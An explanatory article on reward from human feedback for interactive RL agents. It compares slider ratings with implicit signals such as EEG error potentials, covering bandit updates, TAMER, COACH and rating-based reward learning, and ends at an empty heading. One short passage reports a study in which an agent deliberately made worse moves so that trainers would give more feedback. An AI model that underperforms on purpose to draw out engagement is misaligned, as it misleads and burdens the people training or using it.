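# Explicit ratings or implicit signals: choosing the human feedback that rewards an interactive agent

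## How an agent learns from a person's reactions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, or *agent*, takes an action, receives a number called the *reward*, and adjusts its later choices to make the total reward over time as large as possible. In a video game, the reward can simply be the score. When the aim is to suit a particular person, there is no score, so the reward has to come from that person. They can supply it themselves, for instance by moving a slider, or the agent can infer it from their brain activity, their face or what they do next. The agent's designer has to choose between asking and inferring, or combine them.

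Take a virtual-reality controller. A user in a headset and a sensor glove picks up virtual objects, and each time they grab one it turns red. The controller can add a short sound, a vibration on the fingers, both, or neither. People differ in which of these four settings they like, and the controller's job is to find the one this user prefers. (The example comes from *Neuroadaptive haptics* (2025), a small experiment that ran such a controller once on ratings and once on brain signals.) The controller works in a loop:

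1. It picks a setting.
2. The user grabs an object and experiences the result.
3. A *channel* returns a number between 0 and 1. The channel is the whole route from the user's evaluation to the agent: the slider or the electrode cap, plus any *decoder*, a trained classifier that turns a recorded signal into a score.
4. The controller updates its estimate for that setting and picks again.

The agent learns only from the number the feedback channel returns. If a user loved a vibration but the channel returned 0.3, the agent learns as if the vibration was worth 0.3.

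### The bandit problem and the value update

This kind of task is called a *bandit problem*, after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit". The agent chooses from a fixed set of options, each with an unknown average reward, and its choice does not change the situation it faces next. Chess is not a bandit problem, because every move changes the board. The touch controller faces the same four settings on every grab, so it only has to learn the average reward of each.

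For each setting it keeps a *value estimate*, written Q, and after each reward it moves the estimate part of the way towards what it just received:

new Q = old Q + α × (reward − old Q)

The term in brackets is the surprise, the gap between the reward and the estimate. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that gap the update closes. Suppose every estimate starts at 0.5, α is 0.5, and the user rates the vibration setting three times:

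| Rating | Old Q | Rating − old Q | New Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.50 | +0.40 | 0.70 |
| 0.4 | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.55 |
| 0.8 | 0.55 | +0.25 | 0.675 |

The plain average of the three ratings is 0.70. The estimate differs because a fixed α gives recent rewards more weight. The last rating has a weight of one half, the second a quarter and the first an eighth, and the arbitrary starting value has the remaining eighth. Setting α to 1 for the first reward, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on would give the plain average. Many systems use a method between these two. Porssut, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting Virtual Embodiment through Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same update to yes-or-no answers to find how far a virtual hand could drift from the real one before the user noticed. They started α at 0.5 and reduced it towards 0.001, so answers changed the estimates a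 lot at first and hardly at all later.

### Why the agent has to explore

A controller that always picks the setting with the highest Q can easily get stuck on a worse one. Suppose this user would rate the sound setting 0.8 on average and the vibration 0.7, but the glove slipped on the first trial with sound and the rating was 0.2. The estimate for sound drops to 0.35, below the 0.675 for vibration, so the controller never runs another trial with sound, which is the only way to correct the estimate. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) treats the bandit as the simplest case of this conflict between gathering information and earning reward.

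One remedy is *epsilon-greedy* choice, which adds occasional random picks:

choice = the setting with the highest Q, with probability 1 − ε; a random setting, with probability ε

With ε at 0.1, one trial in ten is random. Eventually a random pick lands on sound, the user rates it 0.75, and its estimate rises from 0.35 to 0.55. The random picks never stop, though. If sound averages 0.8 and the other three settings average 0.6, a controller that has already identified sound as the best setting still loses 0.1 × ¾ × 0.2 = 0.015 of reward per trial. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, showed that the accumulated loss grows only logarithmically if ε shrinks in proportion to one over the number of trials. But their method requires a lower bound on the gap between the best option and the runner-up, which a designer rarely has in advance.

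The other common remedy is the *upper-confidence-bound* rule, which directs exploration at the options with the fewest trials:

choice = the setting with the highest value of Q + c × √(ln t / N)

Here t is the number of trials so far, N is the number of those that used a given setting, and c is a constant the designer chooses to control the amount of exploration. Suppose that after 20 trials, vibration has been tried 10 times and has an estimate of 0.70, sound has been tried twice and has an estimate of 0.55, and the remaining settings have been tried 4 times each and have estimates of 0.50. With c at 0.25, vibration scores 0.70 + 0.14 = 0.84, sound scores 0.55 + 0.31 = 0.86, and the others score about 0.72, so the controller tries sound again. If the user now gives it 0.85, its estimate rises to 0.70 and the controller chooses it in the next trial as well.

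Auer and colleagues proved that a version of this rule, with c equal to √2 and Q a plain average, picks any given inferior option at most about 8 ln n / Δ² times in n trials, on average, where Δ is how far that option's expected reward falls below the best option's. This bound is strong for a website with millions of visitors but almost useless for one person in a headset. With a Δ of 0.1 and a session of 100 trials, it allows about 3,700 picks of the wrong setting, far more than the number of trials. Performance in short sessions therefore has to be tested by simulation and experiment. In the simulations that Porssut and colleagues ran before testing people, a mixture of the two rules reached the target level of reward in 150 to 200 trials, while epsilon-greedy alone took 500 to 550. Their pilot participants needed about half an hour for 200 trials, so epsilon-greedy alone would have taken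 more than an hour, too long to be usable.

### Explicit and implicit feedback

*Explicit feedback* is an evaluation the person gives on purpose, such as a slider rating, a key press or a thumbs-up. *Implicit feedback* is an evaluation inferred from signals the person did not intend as an evaluation. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes a similar distinction, based on whether the person provides the feedback deliberately, and allows that implicit feedback can be conscious. A user may notice that they are wincing at a loud sound without intending the wince as a message to the controller.

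That framework separates explicit from implicit feedback by how the agent processes it, as well as by the person's intent. Explicit feedback needs at most a simple fixed translation, so a slider at 0.8 becomes a reward of 0.8. Implicit feedback has to pass through a model with fitted parameters before the agent can use it. The two distinctions usually match, but they don't have to.

A user who knows that a robot's camera monitors their face might frown hard at it to make the robot stop. The frown is explicit feedback because the user is evaluating on purpose, but it still has to go through a face-reading classifier, which can mistake it for concentration. The user has to make a deliberate effort, and the feedback is still subject to decoding errors. Other authors classify feedback by its medium instead of the user's intent. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*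 (Poole and Lee, 2021) classifies facial expressions, body language and tone of voice as implicit feedback, and would probably include the deliberate frown.

When someone deletes a sentence that a writing assistant suggested for an email, the deletion is as deliberate as a thumbs-down, but its purpose is to fix the email, so it is implicit feedback. Inferring that the suggestion was bad can be wrong, because the user may have liked the idea and reworded it. If the software had told the user that deletions train the assistant, and they deleted the sentence for that reason, the feedback would be explicit.

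The decoder trained on ratings is the hardest case to classify as explicit or implicit feedback. In *Neuroadaptive haptics*, users first rated a long series of grabs while electrodes recorded their brain activity, and the researchers fitted a decoder to tell high-rated grabs from low-rated ones. In the later session that used the decoder, users rated nothing and weren't evaluating on purpose, so their feedback was implicit. But the decoder had been fitted entirely to explicit ratings, including any odd rating habits. Decoders can also be trained on targets other than ratings. Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, used light-based measurements of blood flow in the brain to predict how far an agent's action fell short of near-optimal play. Adding a small amount of data from the individual user raised their models' average F1 score,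 a standard measure of classification quality, by 17% with two classes and 41% with more. That approach needs a task with a known right answer, which the touch controller doesn't have because its purpose is to find out what the user prefers.

Implicit feedback also covers two kinds of evidence, behaviour and bodily signals. Behaviour is what people do for their own purposes, such as deleting, skipping, turning the volume down or going back to an earlier setting. A program can often log it without extra equipment, but it may come long after the event and has many possible causes. Bodily signals include heart rate, blood pressure and brain activity. One example is the error-related potential, a change in the brain's electrical activity within about a second of noticing an error. *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* (Xavier Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis,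 2022) reviews its use as a source of reward. Bodily signals can be fast and hard to fake, but measuring them requires sensors on the body. Poole and Lee put them in a separate category, "intrinsic" feedback. Facial expressions fall between behaviour and bodily signals, because anyone can see them but people only partly control them.

### Noise, bias and drift

Whichever channel supplies the reward, it can be wrong in three ways, and they do different damage.

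*Random noise* is variation that averages out over repetitions. A user who thinks the vibration deserves 0.7 drags the slider to 0.65 on one trial and 0.78 on another because hand movements are imprecise. In the brain-signal channel, a user may clench their jaw on one trial, which contaminates the recording and shifts the score, and relax it on the next. Repetition reduces this noise slowly, and the average of twenty independent ratings still varies a little over a fifth as much as a single rating.

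*Bias* is a consistent error, so more trials do not reduce it. If the slider handle starts in the middle on every trial, users who stop dragging early will keep landing too close to 0.5, which *Neuroadaptive haptics* raises as a possible flaw in its own ratings. A decoder can also be biased, because vibration motors disturb the electrical recording directly. Unless the processing removes this interference, the decoder could score every vibrating setting higher regardless of what the user felt. The decoder's bias would be worse in this example. A pull towards the middle narrows the gap between sound at 0.8 and vibration at 0.7 but leaves sound ahead, whereas adding 0.15 to every vibrating setting puts vibration ahead.

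*Drift* is a change over time in how a person rates, or a decoder scores, the same experience. Porssut and colleagues point out that people may come to tolerate a distortion that bothered them at first, or tire and answer wrongly. A person might rate the same vibration 0.6 on the slider at the start of the hour and 0.8 at the end. A decoder fitted to an alert user can also lose accuracy once that user is tired, even if their opinion of the vibration hasn't changed. Drift undermines the exploration guarantees from Auer and colleagues, which assume that each option's average reward stays constant. It also makes the learning rate α harder to choose, because a large value keeps the estimates current but makes them sensitive to noise, while a small value smooths out the noise but lets the estimates fall behind.

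### What depends on the choice

In the touch experiment, users gave each rating by reaching out, grabbing a virtual handle and dragging it, which took real effort when repeated many times. Asking for ratings also interrupts the user, which matters when the agent is adjusting how absorbing the experience feels. The decoder later spared users this work, but only after they had been fitted with an electrode cap and had rated enough grabs to train it. Porssut and colleagues also expect physiological signals to be noisier than direct answers, and a noisier reward means more trials, many of them with settings the user dislikes. Neither signal is a direct measure of preference. Users moved the slider to rate whether the virtual experience matched real ones, and a person can prefer the less realistic setting. A decoder score of 0.3 may reflect dislike, or only surprise.

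## The case for asking people to rate

Someone who rates an agent with a slider knows what is being asked and can answer with the agent's next choice in mind. A user who can't stand the sound setting can give it a zero, and another zero if the controller tries it again. Nobody has to fit an electrode cap or train a decoder first, so the feedback is usable from the first trial. The user can see exactly which number went to the controller, as can a designer who later wants to know why it settled on vibration. Poole and Lee describe explicit feedback as the standard medium in the field, usually given through a button push or very simple language.

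Its proponents also argue that judging is easier than other ways of teaching a machine. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) compares judging with demonstration and advice. To demonstrate a task, a person has to be able to control the agent, which most people can't do if the agent is a helicopter. To give advice, they have to know what the agent should have done instead. Language models have made advice much easier to give since 2009, but people still often know that something feels wrong without knowing why. A user of the touch controller can't demonstrate the right vibration and probably can't describe it, but they can rate the one they just felt.

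### TAMER: predicting the person's feedback

Knox and Stone called their method TAMER, for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". They tested it on Tetris, among other tasks. A trainer watched the agent place blocks and pressed one key for approval and another for disapproval. The agent used these key presses to fit a model that predicts the feedback for any possible move, and it always made the move with the highest predicted feedback.

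Most reinforcement learning agents add up the rewards they expect in the future. A TAMER agent uses only the next piece of feedback, on the assumption that the trainer has already considered the consequences. In Tetris, for example, a person who sees a block leave a hole can punish the move at once, long before the hole leads to a loss. The agent then only has to fit a function to labelled examples, which is much easier than working out which of several hundred moves lost the game.

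The model describes each move by a list of numbers f, such as the change in the height of each column, and gives each number a weight w. Its prediction is the weighted sum w·f. When the trainer gives feedback h, the agent updates the weights:

new w = old w + α × (h − w·f) × f

If f only records which of four settings the controller used, this update is the same as the one for the value estimate Q in a bandit problem. When the trainer presses nothing, the agent does not update the model, because the trainer may be distracted or may have stopped training.

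Feedback also arrives late. In Knox and Stone's other task, Mountain Car, a simulated car rocks back and forth to get out of a valley and acts about every 0.15 seconds, so by the time the trainer reacts the car has already done something else. TAMER spreads the credit over recent actions according to how likely each one is to be the target. For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone assumed that the delay was equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. Suppose the trainer presses a key just as an action ends:

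| Time before the key press | Overlap with the 0.2–0.6 s window | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0–0.15 s | none | 0 |
| 0.15–0.30 s | 0.10 s | 0.25 |
| 0.30–0.45 s | 0.15 s | 0.375 |
| 0.45–0.60 s | 0.15 s | 0.375 |

The agent then applies the update to the mixture of these actions, weighted by credit.

Nine people trained Tetris agents, and on their third attempt the agents cleared an average of 66 lines in the third game. The strongest automatic methods of the time learned nothing in their first 500 games but eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines. Human feedback therefore led to faster learning at first but much lower scores in the end. Nineteen people trained Mountain Car agents, which on average did better over 20 attempts than a standard learning algorithm. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen. *Deep TAMER* (2017) extended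 the method to complex inputs such as game images, using a neural network as the model.

TAMER agents didn't need random exploration in these tasks. If the agent keeps making a bad move, the trainer keeps punishing it until the agent predicts better feedback for another move. But Knox and Stone note that this fails when the trainer doesn't know how good an action is, which is normal for the touch controller. A user who has never felt sound and vibration together can't steer the controller towards that setting, so the controller still needs an exploration rule.

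### COACH: feedback relative to current behaviour

TAMER works best if the same action always earns the same feedback. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people's feedback is that consistent. They asked people online to train a virtual dog to walk to a goal without stepping on certain cells. After every step, participants gave feedback on a slider from −50 to 50, with labels ranging from scolding and a mild electric shock to praise and treats. The dog's behaviour was scripted. In the first two walks, its behaviour was bad, all right or good, depending on the participant's group. In the third walk, every dog took the same "all right" route, which avoided the forbidden cells but wasn't the shortest.

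People praised or punished the first step of that third walk depending on what their dog had done before. It earned an average of +9.8 from people whose dog had been bad, −18.3 from people whose dog had been all right and −10.8 from people whose dog had been good.

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that people's feedback resembles the *advantage* of an action, which is the value of that action minus the value of what the agent currently does on average:

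A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The advantage of action a in situation s is Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q is the total reward expected after taking a and V is the total expected from the agent's usual behaviour. Suppose three actions have Q values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. If the agent nearly always takes the worst action, the middle one has an advantage of about +0.3. Once the agent nearly always takes the best action, the middle one has an advantage of about −0.4. A trainer whose feedback follows the advantage therefore praises partial progress at first and later punishes the agent for falling back to it. The trainer can also stop praising a habit once the agent has it, because its advantage is then close to zero.

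The dog experiment shows that people's feedback depends on earlier behaviour, but not that it follows the advantage formula. Under the formula, the dog that had been good and got worse should have received the harshest feedback of the three groups. The harshest average feedback went instead to the dog that repeated its usual "all right" walk, which has an advantage of zero, but the difference between those two groups wasn't statistically significant.

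The algorithm built on this idea is COACH, short for "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans". It has no model of the trainer. The feedback f directly changes the parameters θ that set the agent's probability π of taking each action:

change in θ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

The term ∇π(s, a) is the direction of change in θ that raises the probability of action a fastest. Positive feedback makes the action more likely and negative feedback makes it less likely. Dividing by π gives rare actions a larger correction, because the agent gets fewer chances to learn about them.

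One of the paper's authors used COACH to train a small wheeled robot in five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. TAMER learned only the three simpler ones and tended to forget. In one case, the trainer taught the TAMER robot to stay still near a ball by pressing the reward button many times in quick succession, then taught it to drive towards a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but it drove off after the trainer rewarded it with a single press. The single press had lowered TAMER's estimate of the value of staying still to below its estimate for driving. With COACH, any positive feedback strengthens the behaviour.

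Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH can behave sub-optimally even when the feedback is a true advantage. They proposed a variant and proved that it converges. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) adapted COACH to learn from raw pixels in Minecraft.

A controller that uses slider ratings directly in the Q update treats them the way TAMER does. If users rate each setting relative to the ones they just felt, a mediocre vibration will get a high rating after three annoying settings and a lower one later, when the controller mostly picks good settings. Presenting the settings in random order would spread this effect evenly, but an adaptive controller can't do that for long without defeating its purpose.

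### Rating-based learning: from classes to a reward function

TAMER and COACH both need a person who watches the agent live. White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, instead showed people one- or two-second clips of a simulated robot and asked them to put each clip in a class, such as "bad", "neutral" or "good". Their method looks for a reward function, which assigns a number to every action in every situation, that would explain these ratings. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the robot on that function. The search for the reward function has four steps:

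1. Add up the predicted rewards in each clip and rescale the totals, so that the worst clip has a total R of 0 and the best has 1.
2. Sort the clips by R and set class boundaries B₀ = 0, B₁, …, Bₙ = 1, so that each class contains as many clips as the person put in it.
3. Calculate the probability that the person would choose class i for a clip: P(i) = exp(−k(R − Bᵢ)(R − Bᵢ₊₁)) / Σⱼ exp(−k(R − Bⱼ)(R − Bⱼ₊₁)).
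4. Adjust the reward function to reduce the loss, which is the sum of −ln P(class the person chose) over all clips.

The product (R − Bᵢ)(R − Bᵢ₊₁) is negative only when R lies between the two boundaries, so the class whose range contains R always gets the highest probability. The constant k reflects how consistent the person is. With three classes, boundaries at 0.3 and 0.7, and k = 10, a clip with R = 0.5 has a 67% probability of "neutral" and 16.5% each for "bad" and "good". The clip adds 0.40 to the loss if the person chose "neutral" and 1.80 if they chose "good". In the second case, the method raises the predicted rewards in that clip.

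Step 2 lets the method adapt to harsh and lenient raters. If a rater calls 70% of the clips bad, the method puts the lowest 70% of the totals in the "bad" class.

The usual alternative to ratings is to show people two clips and ask which is better. People can't use this choice to say that both clips are terrible, or that one is far better than the other. White and colleagues compared the two methods with 20 participants, who each spent 30 minutes on each method in random order. The robots that learned from ratings did about as well as those that learned from preferences in one task and better in another. Robots learned the third task, a backflip that had no score, with both methods. Participants gave 14.0 ratings a minute but 8.7 preferences, and found giving preferences more demanding and more frustrating. But they were evenly split on which method they liked more.

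Preferences were slower to give partly because each one required watching two clips. Participants watched 17.4 clips a minute when giving preferences, more than when giving ratings. The study used only two rating classes, so each rating carried no more information than a preference. It shows that a quick good-or-bad judgement is at least as useful as a comparison, but it didn't test whether non-experts do better with a finer scale.

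Several newer methods change the loss. Wu, White and colleagues object in *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) that the original loss treats classes as unrelated categories, even though a rating of 3 is closer to 4 than to 1. This objection seems overstated, because the boundaries put the classes in order along one scale. In the example above, a clip with R = 0.9 adds 1.6 to the loss if the person rated it "neutral" and 5.8 if they rated it "bad". Wu and colleagues added a second term for predicting each rating directly as a number. This improved results in six simulated tasks, but all the ratings came from a formula rather than from people. *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses the rated clips to train the agent's behaviour directly, steering it further away from low-rated examples than from high-rated ones.

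Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, raise a better objection. White's loss pulls every clip in a middle class towards the same total, 0.5 in the example, even if the person thought some of those clips were nearly good. Their method, R4, drops the boundaries. It picks one clip from each class, ranks the clips by predicted total, and compares the ranks with the classes:

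loss = (1/n) × Σ (predicted rank − class)²

If the person put three clips in classes 1, 2 and 0, and the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67. Clips in the same class can now have different totals as long as the order between classes is right. Kharyal and colleagues proved that, with exact ranks, the reward functions that minimize this loss are exactly those that put the classes in the person's order. The proof assumes that people rate without error and by a fixed standard, which the dog experiment gives good reason to doubt. R4 still beat White's method in both simulated robot tasks tested with real ratings from eight people.

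### Buttons, classes and sliders

| Instrument | What the user can express | What the agent can't learn from one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two buttons | Good or bad | How good or how bad |
| Rating classes | A level on an ordered scale | Differences within a class |
| Continuous slider | Small differences in strength | Whether a small difference is opinion or hand movement |

A button can convey strength if presses add up, as they did for the robot that stayed near the ball, but the user has to press more times to express a stronger opinion. A slider lets the user express a strong opinion in one movement, though its extra precision is only useful if people can reproduce their ratings. A choice between two buttons carries at most 1 bit of information, and a choice among five classes at most 2.3 bits. A slider with 100 positions could carry 6.6 bits, but if a user's rating of the same experience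 can fall anywhere within 0.1 of their real opinion on a scale from 0 to 1, only about five levels are distinguishable, and the slider is no better than five classes.

There is little direct evidence on how fine the scale should be. In White's study, one author rated clips of a running robot using scales of two to eight classes, and the robot learned better with three to seven classes than with two or eight. This result comes from a single expert rater and three runs per setting. Participants in Kharyal and colleagues' study could choose the number of classes and used between four and twelve, so a single fixed scale probably won't suit everyone.

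*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) tested continuous feedback on a larger scale. Fifty people watched an agent play simple video games and moved the mouse up and down a slider, without clicking, to show how well it was doing. With ten minutes of this feedback, agents in the two harder games reached success rates up to 40 percentage points higher than an improved version of Deep TAMER. The comparison doesn't isolate the slider's effect, because only the GUIDE agents received the game's own reward for finding the target.

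People also use a continuous scale differently over time. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, found that the same person often gave very different scores to near-identical behaviour at different points in the session. They therefore compared scores only within five-second windows. Each window's ten scores make 45 pairs, and a pair counts as a tie if its scores differ by less than 5% of the range. A reward model trained on these pairs beat GUIDE's in all three games when the feedback came from the 15 people who did best on cognitive tests. With feedback from all 50 people, it did slightly worse in one game.

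Ji and Chen got their best results by having the 50 people's reward models vote on each pair. That works when everyone wants the agent to find the treasure. It would not help the touch controller, which has to learn the differences in taste that a vote would average away. *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"* (2023) also defends finer scores as a teaching signal, even though they are inconsistent.

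### Effort and interruption

The main objection to asking for ratings is that it takes effort and attention from the user. The measured effort is low, at least in short sessions. After giving 100 ratings in one or both tasks, the participants in Kharyal's study put their overall workload at 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. But rating clips was all they had to do, so the score doesn't include the burden of rating when it interrupts another activity, as it would with the touch controller.

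People also give less feedback as a session goes on. Most of the Tetris trainers stopped by the end of the fifth game, and said they didn't think they could train the agent to play any better. MacGlashan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which feedback also tapered off, and point out that this can mean the trainers are tired or the agent is already doing what they want. The agent can't tell which. Silence does little harm if the user is satisfied, but if the user is tired, it leaves the agent with old estimates.

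An agent can get more feedback by behaving worse. In *How Humans Teach Agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues had an agent choose actions it believed to be worse when the trainer's feedback became less frequent, and the mistakes encouraged people to respond. This might be acceptable in training, but it makes little sense for a product meant to give the user a good experience.

Proponents' better reply is to ask less often and choose when to ask. R4 asks frequently at the start of training and less often later. In two of three tasks with simulated ratings, it did about as well without this schedule and without its method for choosing clips, so the schedule may not add much. *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023) lets users skip a difficult clip or switch to less frequent scoring, and shows them four clips they scored earlier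 as a reference. In a small test with real users, about 300 scores were enough to train a simulated robot arm to press a button. GUIDE goes further by training a model of the person's feedback during the session, which provides feedback after the person leaves.

These savings depend on the agent generalising from one situation to another. A robot that learns why one clip was bad can apply that to thousands of similar movements. The touch controller has only four settings, and a rating of one may reveal little about the others. The controller can still save the user effort by asking mainly about settings whose estimates are close or uncertain. If a rating takes four seconds, rating all 200 trials takes over 13 minutes, and rating every fourth trial takes a little over three. With a quarter as many ratings spread evenly over the settings, the random error in each average doubles. The user still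 goes through the other 150 trials, from which the controller learns nothing.

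## The case for reading signals people give off anyway

An agent that reads people's reactions can learn from every trial without asking for a rating. The touch controller's user grabs an object, feels the vibration and reaches for the next one, while electrodes record a response to each grab. In 200 trials the controller receives 200 rewards, compared with 50 if it asked for a rating on every fourth trial, and the user never has to stop to move a slider.

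People also react to machines whether or not anyone records their reactions. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out that people scowl at robot vacuums and raise their eyebrows at cruise control. The researchers expect such reactions to be less informative than explicit feedback over the same period, but using them requires no extra effort from the user.

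The case for implicit signals is stronger when the agent moves quickly, because people then rate its moves less accurately. Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, asked online workers to watch an agent in a maze and press one key for each right move and another for each wrong one. With 1.5 seconds between moves, the workers correctly marked 74% of the right moves and 53% of the wrong ones. With half a second between moves, these figures fell to 56% and 22%, even after the researchers excluded everyone who responded to less than half of the moves. On the same game at the slower speed, their brain-signal decoder correctly classified 70% of the right moves and 73% of the wrong ones, so it was no better than the workers at recognizing right moves but caught many more mistakes. The comparison probably favors the decoder,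 because the key presses came from anonymous online workers and the brain signals from volunteers in a laboratory.

Some people can't press a key. Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026), in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, argue that even systems that read faces and gestures exclude people who have difficulty moving or speaking, whereas brain signals require neither movement nor speech. This may be the best reason to use brain signals, but they still need testing with people who have these difficulties. The study's participants were aged 19 to 27, and many also steered a robot with a game controller.

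A weaker argument is that brain signals reveal opinions people can't put into words. Kim, Kirchner and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, give the example of an observer who finds a robot strange without knowing why. But that observer can still give the robot a low rating on a slider, which doesn't require a reason.

### Error-related potentials

The best-studied brain signal for this purpose is the error-related potential, a change in voltage that an electroencephalogram (EEG) measures at electrodes on the scalp. In a single trial, the change is small compared with the brain's other electrical activity, so researchers make it visible by averaging many trials with an error and subtracting the average of many trials without one.

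In the early 1990s, researchers found that people who pressed the wrong key in a fast reaction test showed a negative peak in brain voltage about 50 to 200 milliseconds later, usually followed by a positive wave at 200 to 500 milliseconds. Later studies found similar responses to machines' mistakes, both when a machine does something other than what the person commanded (an *interaction error*) and when a person watches a machine they don't control make a mistake (an *observation error*). In one interaction error experiment, with a cursor that sometimes moved the wrong way, the voltage had positive peaks at about 200 and 320 milliseconds and negative peaks at about 250 and 450.

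Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues tried to identify which peaks define each kind of error but couldn't. The timing of the peaks differs between studies, even when the tasks are similar. A decoder therefore usually has to learn from examples what the response looks like, and the designer has to check that the task produces one. It isn't clear that using the touch controller would, because a user who grabs a virtual object hasn't told the controller which vibration to play, so their brain may not treat an unpleasant vibration as an error.

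### From electrodes to reward

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, a person made a hand gesture and a robot arm moved in response. A wrong movement was an interaction error. The system turned each movement into a reward as follows:

1. Sixty-four electrodes record the voltage on the scalp 5,000 times a second.
2. The software cuts out the section from 0.1 seconds before the robot starts moving to 1 second after. It can't centre this section on the moment the person notices a mistake, because nobody knows when that is.
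3. It subtracts each electrode's average, keeps 50 samples a second and applies a band-pass filter, which removes everything outside a chosen range of frequencies. The range here is 0.5 to 10 Hz, which contains most of the error response but excludes slow voltage drifts and much of the faster muscle activity.
4. A spatial filter combines the 64 signals into eight weighted mixtures in which the error response stands out more clearly from the background.
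5. The software takes 35 samples from each mixture, covering 0.7 seconds. These 280 numbers are the features.
6. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a learned weight and adds up the results. A total above a threshold counts as an error.
7. The agent receives a reward of 0 for an error and 1 otherwise.

The system ran the classifier on two windows, the second starting 0.1 seconds after the first, and gave a reward of 1 only if it detected no error response in either. This rule catches more mistakes than using one window but also produces more false alarms. In the simulated version of the experiment, the decoder caught 95% of the robot's mistakes and wrongly reported an error after 14% of its correct movements.

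To train the classifier, each participant first watched 360 robot movements, 40 of them deliberately wrong. This took about 24 minutes with a simulated robot and 48 minutes with a real one.

A reward of 0 or 1 discards information about how clear the response was. Many newer decoders are neural networks that give each class a score, s, and convert the scores into a probability of error:

p = exp(s_error) / (exp(s_error) + exp(s_correct))

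The reward can then be 1 − p, which lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a grab with the vibration setting scores 1.2 for "error" and 0.2 for "correct". The probability of error, p, is 0.73, so the reward is 0.27. If the value estimate for vibration was 0.70 and the learning rate is 0.5, the estimate drops to 0.485.

That 0.27 reflects how likely it is that the user noticed an error, not how much they disliked the vibration. A trivial but obvious mistake can therefore earn a lower reward than a serious one that is hard to detect. Detection varied with the type of mistake in Xu and colleagues' maze game, where the decoder recognised 77% of the mistakes in which the agent moved to a wrong cell but 72% of those in which it wrongly stayed where it was. An agent that learned from this decoder would be penalised slightly less often for wrongly standing still than for moving to a wrong cell.

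### Learning gestures from live brain signals

The robot arm in the 2017 experiment could move left, right or forward, and the user controlled it with three hand gestures. The robot had to learn to tell the gestures apart and to match each one to a movement. It learned both together by solving a *contextual bandit problem*, in which the agent receives some information before each choice. The information came from a sensor that measured the direction of the user's palm and how far the hand was closed. For each movement, the algorithm learned weights that predicted the reward from these measurements. It then chose the movement with the highest sum of predicted reward and a bonus for uncertainty, much like the upper-confidence-bound rule.

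If the robot moved forward after the user made a fist, and the decoder found no error response, the robot became more likely to move forward the next time it detected a similar hand shape. It could learn this way without anyone labeling the gestures. With the real robot, users could choose freely which gesture to make, so only they knew which movement was right.

| | Simulated robot | Real robot |
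|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 7 | 7 |
| Average balanced accuracy | 91% | 90% |
| Range across people | 84–99% | 73–98% |
| Robot movements per person | 90 | 60 |
| Average number of wrong movements | 9.6 | 4.9 |

In both versions, each response decoded from a person's brain signals could change the robot's next choice. The simulated robot made mistakes significantly less often in the second half of the session than in the first. This is strong evidence that brain signals alone can train an agent on a small task with a clear right answer.

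Before each session, the researchers trained the robot's algorithm on another person's gestures, presenting each type three times with perfect feedback. When they skipped this step with one participant, the robot still learned, and the decoder's balanced accuracy was 85%.

The accuracy figures for the real robot are also based on very few mistakes. The decoder caught only three of six mistakes for one of the seven people and four of seven for another. The robot still chose the right movement about 90% of the time for both, perhaps because earlier training had already taught it most of what it needed.

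### Collecting the feedback before training

Xu and colleagues aimed instead in 2020 to reduce the time people spend watching. When their agent needed a judgement on every move it made while learning the maze, each person had to supply about 2,070 judgements on average, which took 52 minutes at 1.5 seconds per move. They then recorded people's responses to 20 games before training began, which required about 506 judgements, or 13 minutes. They used these responses to learn a reward function that could supply rewards for moves nobody had watched.

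The agent learned 2.25 times as fast with this reward function as without brain signals. The researchers weighted the function heavily at first and less as training went on, so that decoding errors would have less influence later. The five people in this test supplied real responses to the maze game, but they didn't watch the agent learn from those responses.

They also tested whether a decoder trained on one game would work on another. They measured the area under the curve, which is the probability that a decoder scores a random mistake as more error-like than a random correct move, with chance at 0.5. On the maze, a decoder trained on the maze itself reached 0.89, one trained on a game about catching a falling egg reached 0.81, and one trained on a simple cursor game reached 0.69. A designer could therefore train the decoder on an easy game with known right answers and use it elsewhere,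 though the loss of accuracy depends heavily on the game. A dropped egg is more like a wrong move in a maze than an unpleasant vibration is, so accuracy might fall further with the touch controller.

### Graded rewards from recorded signals

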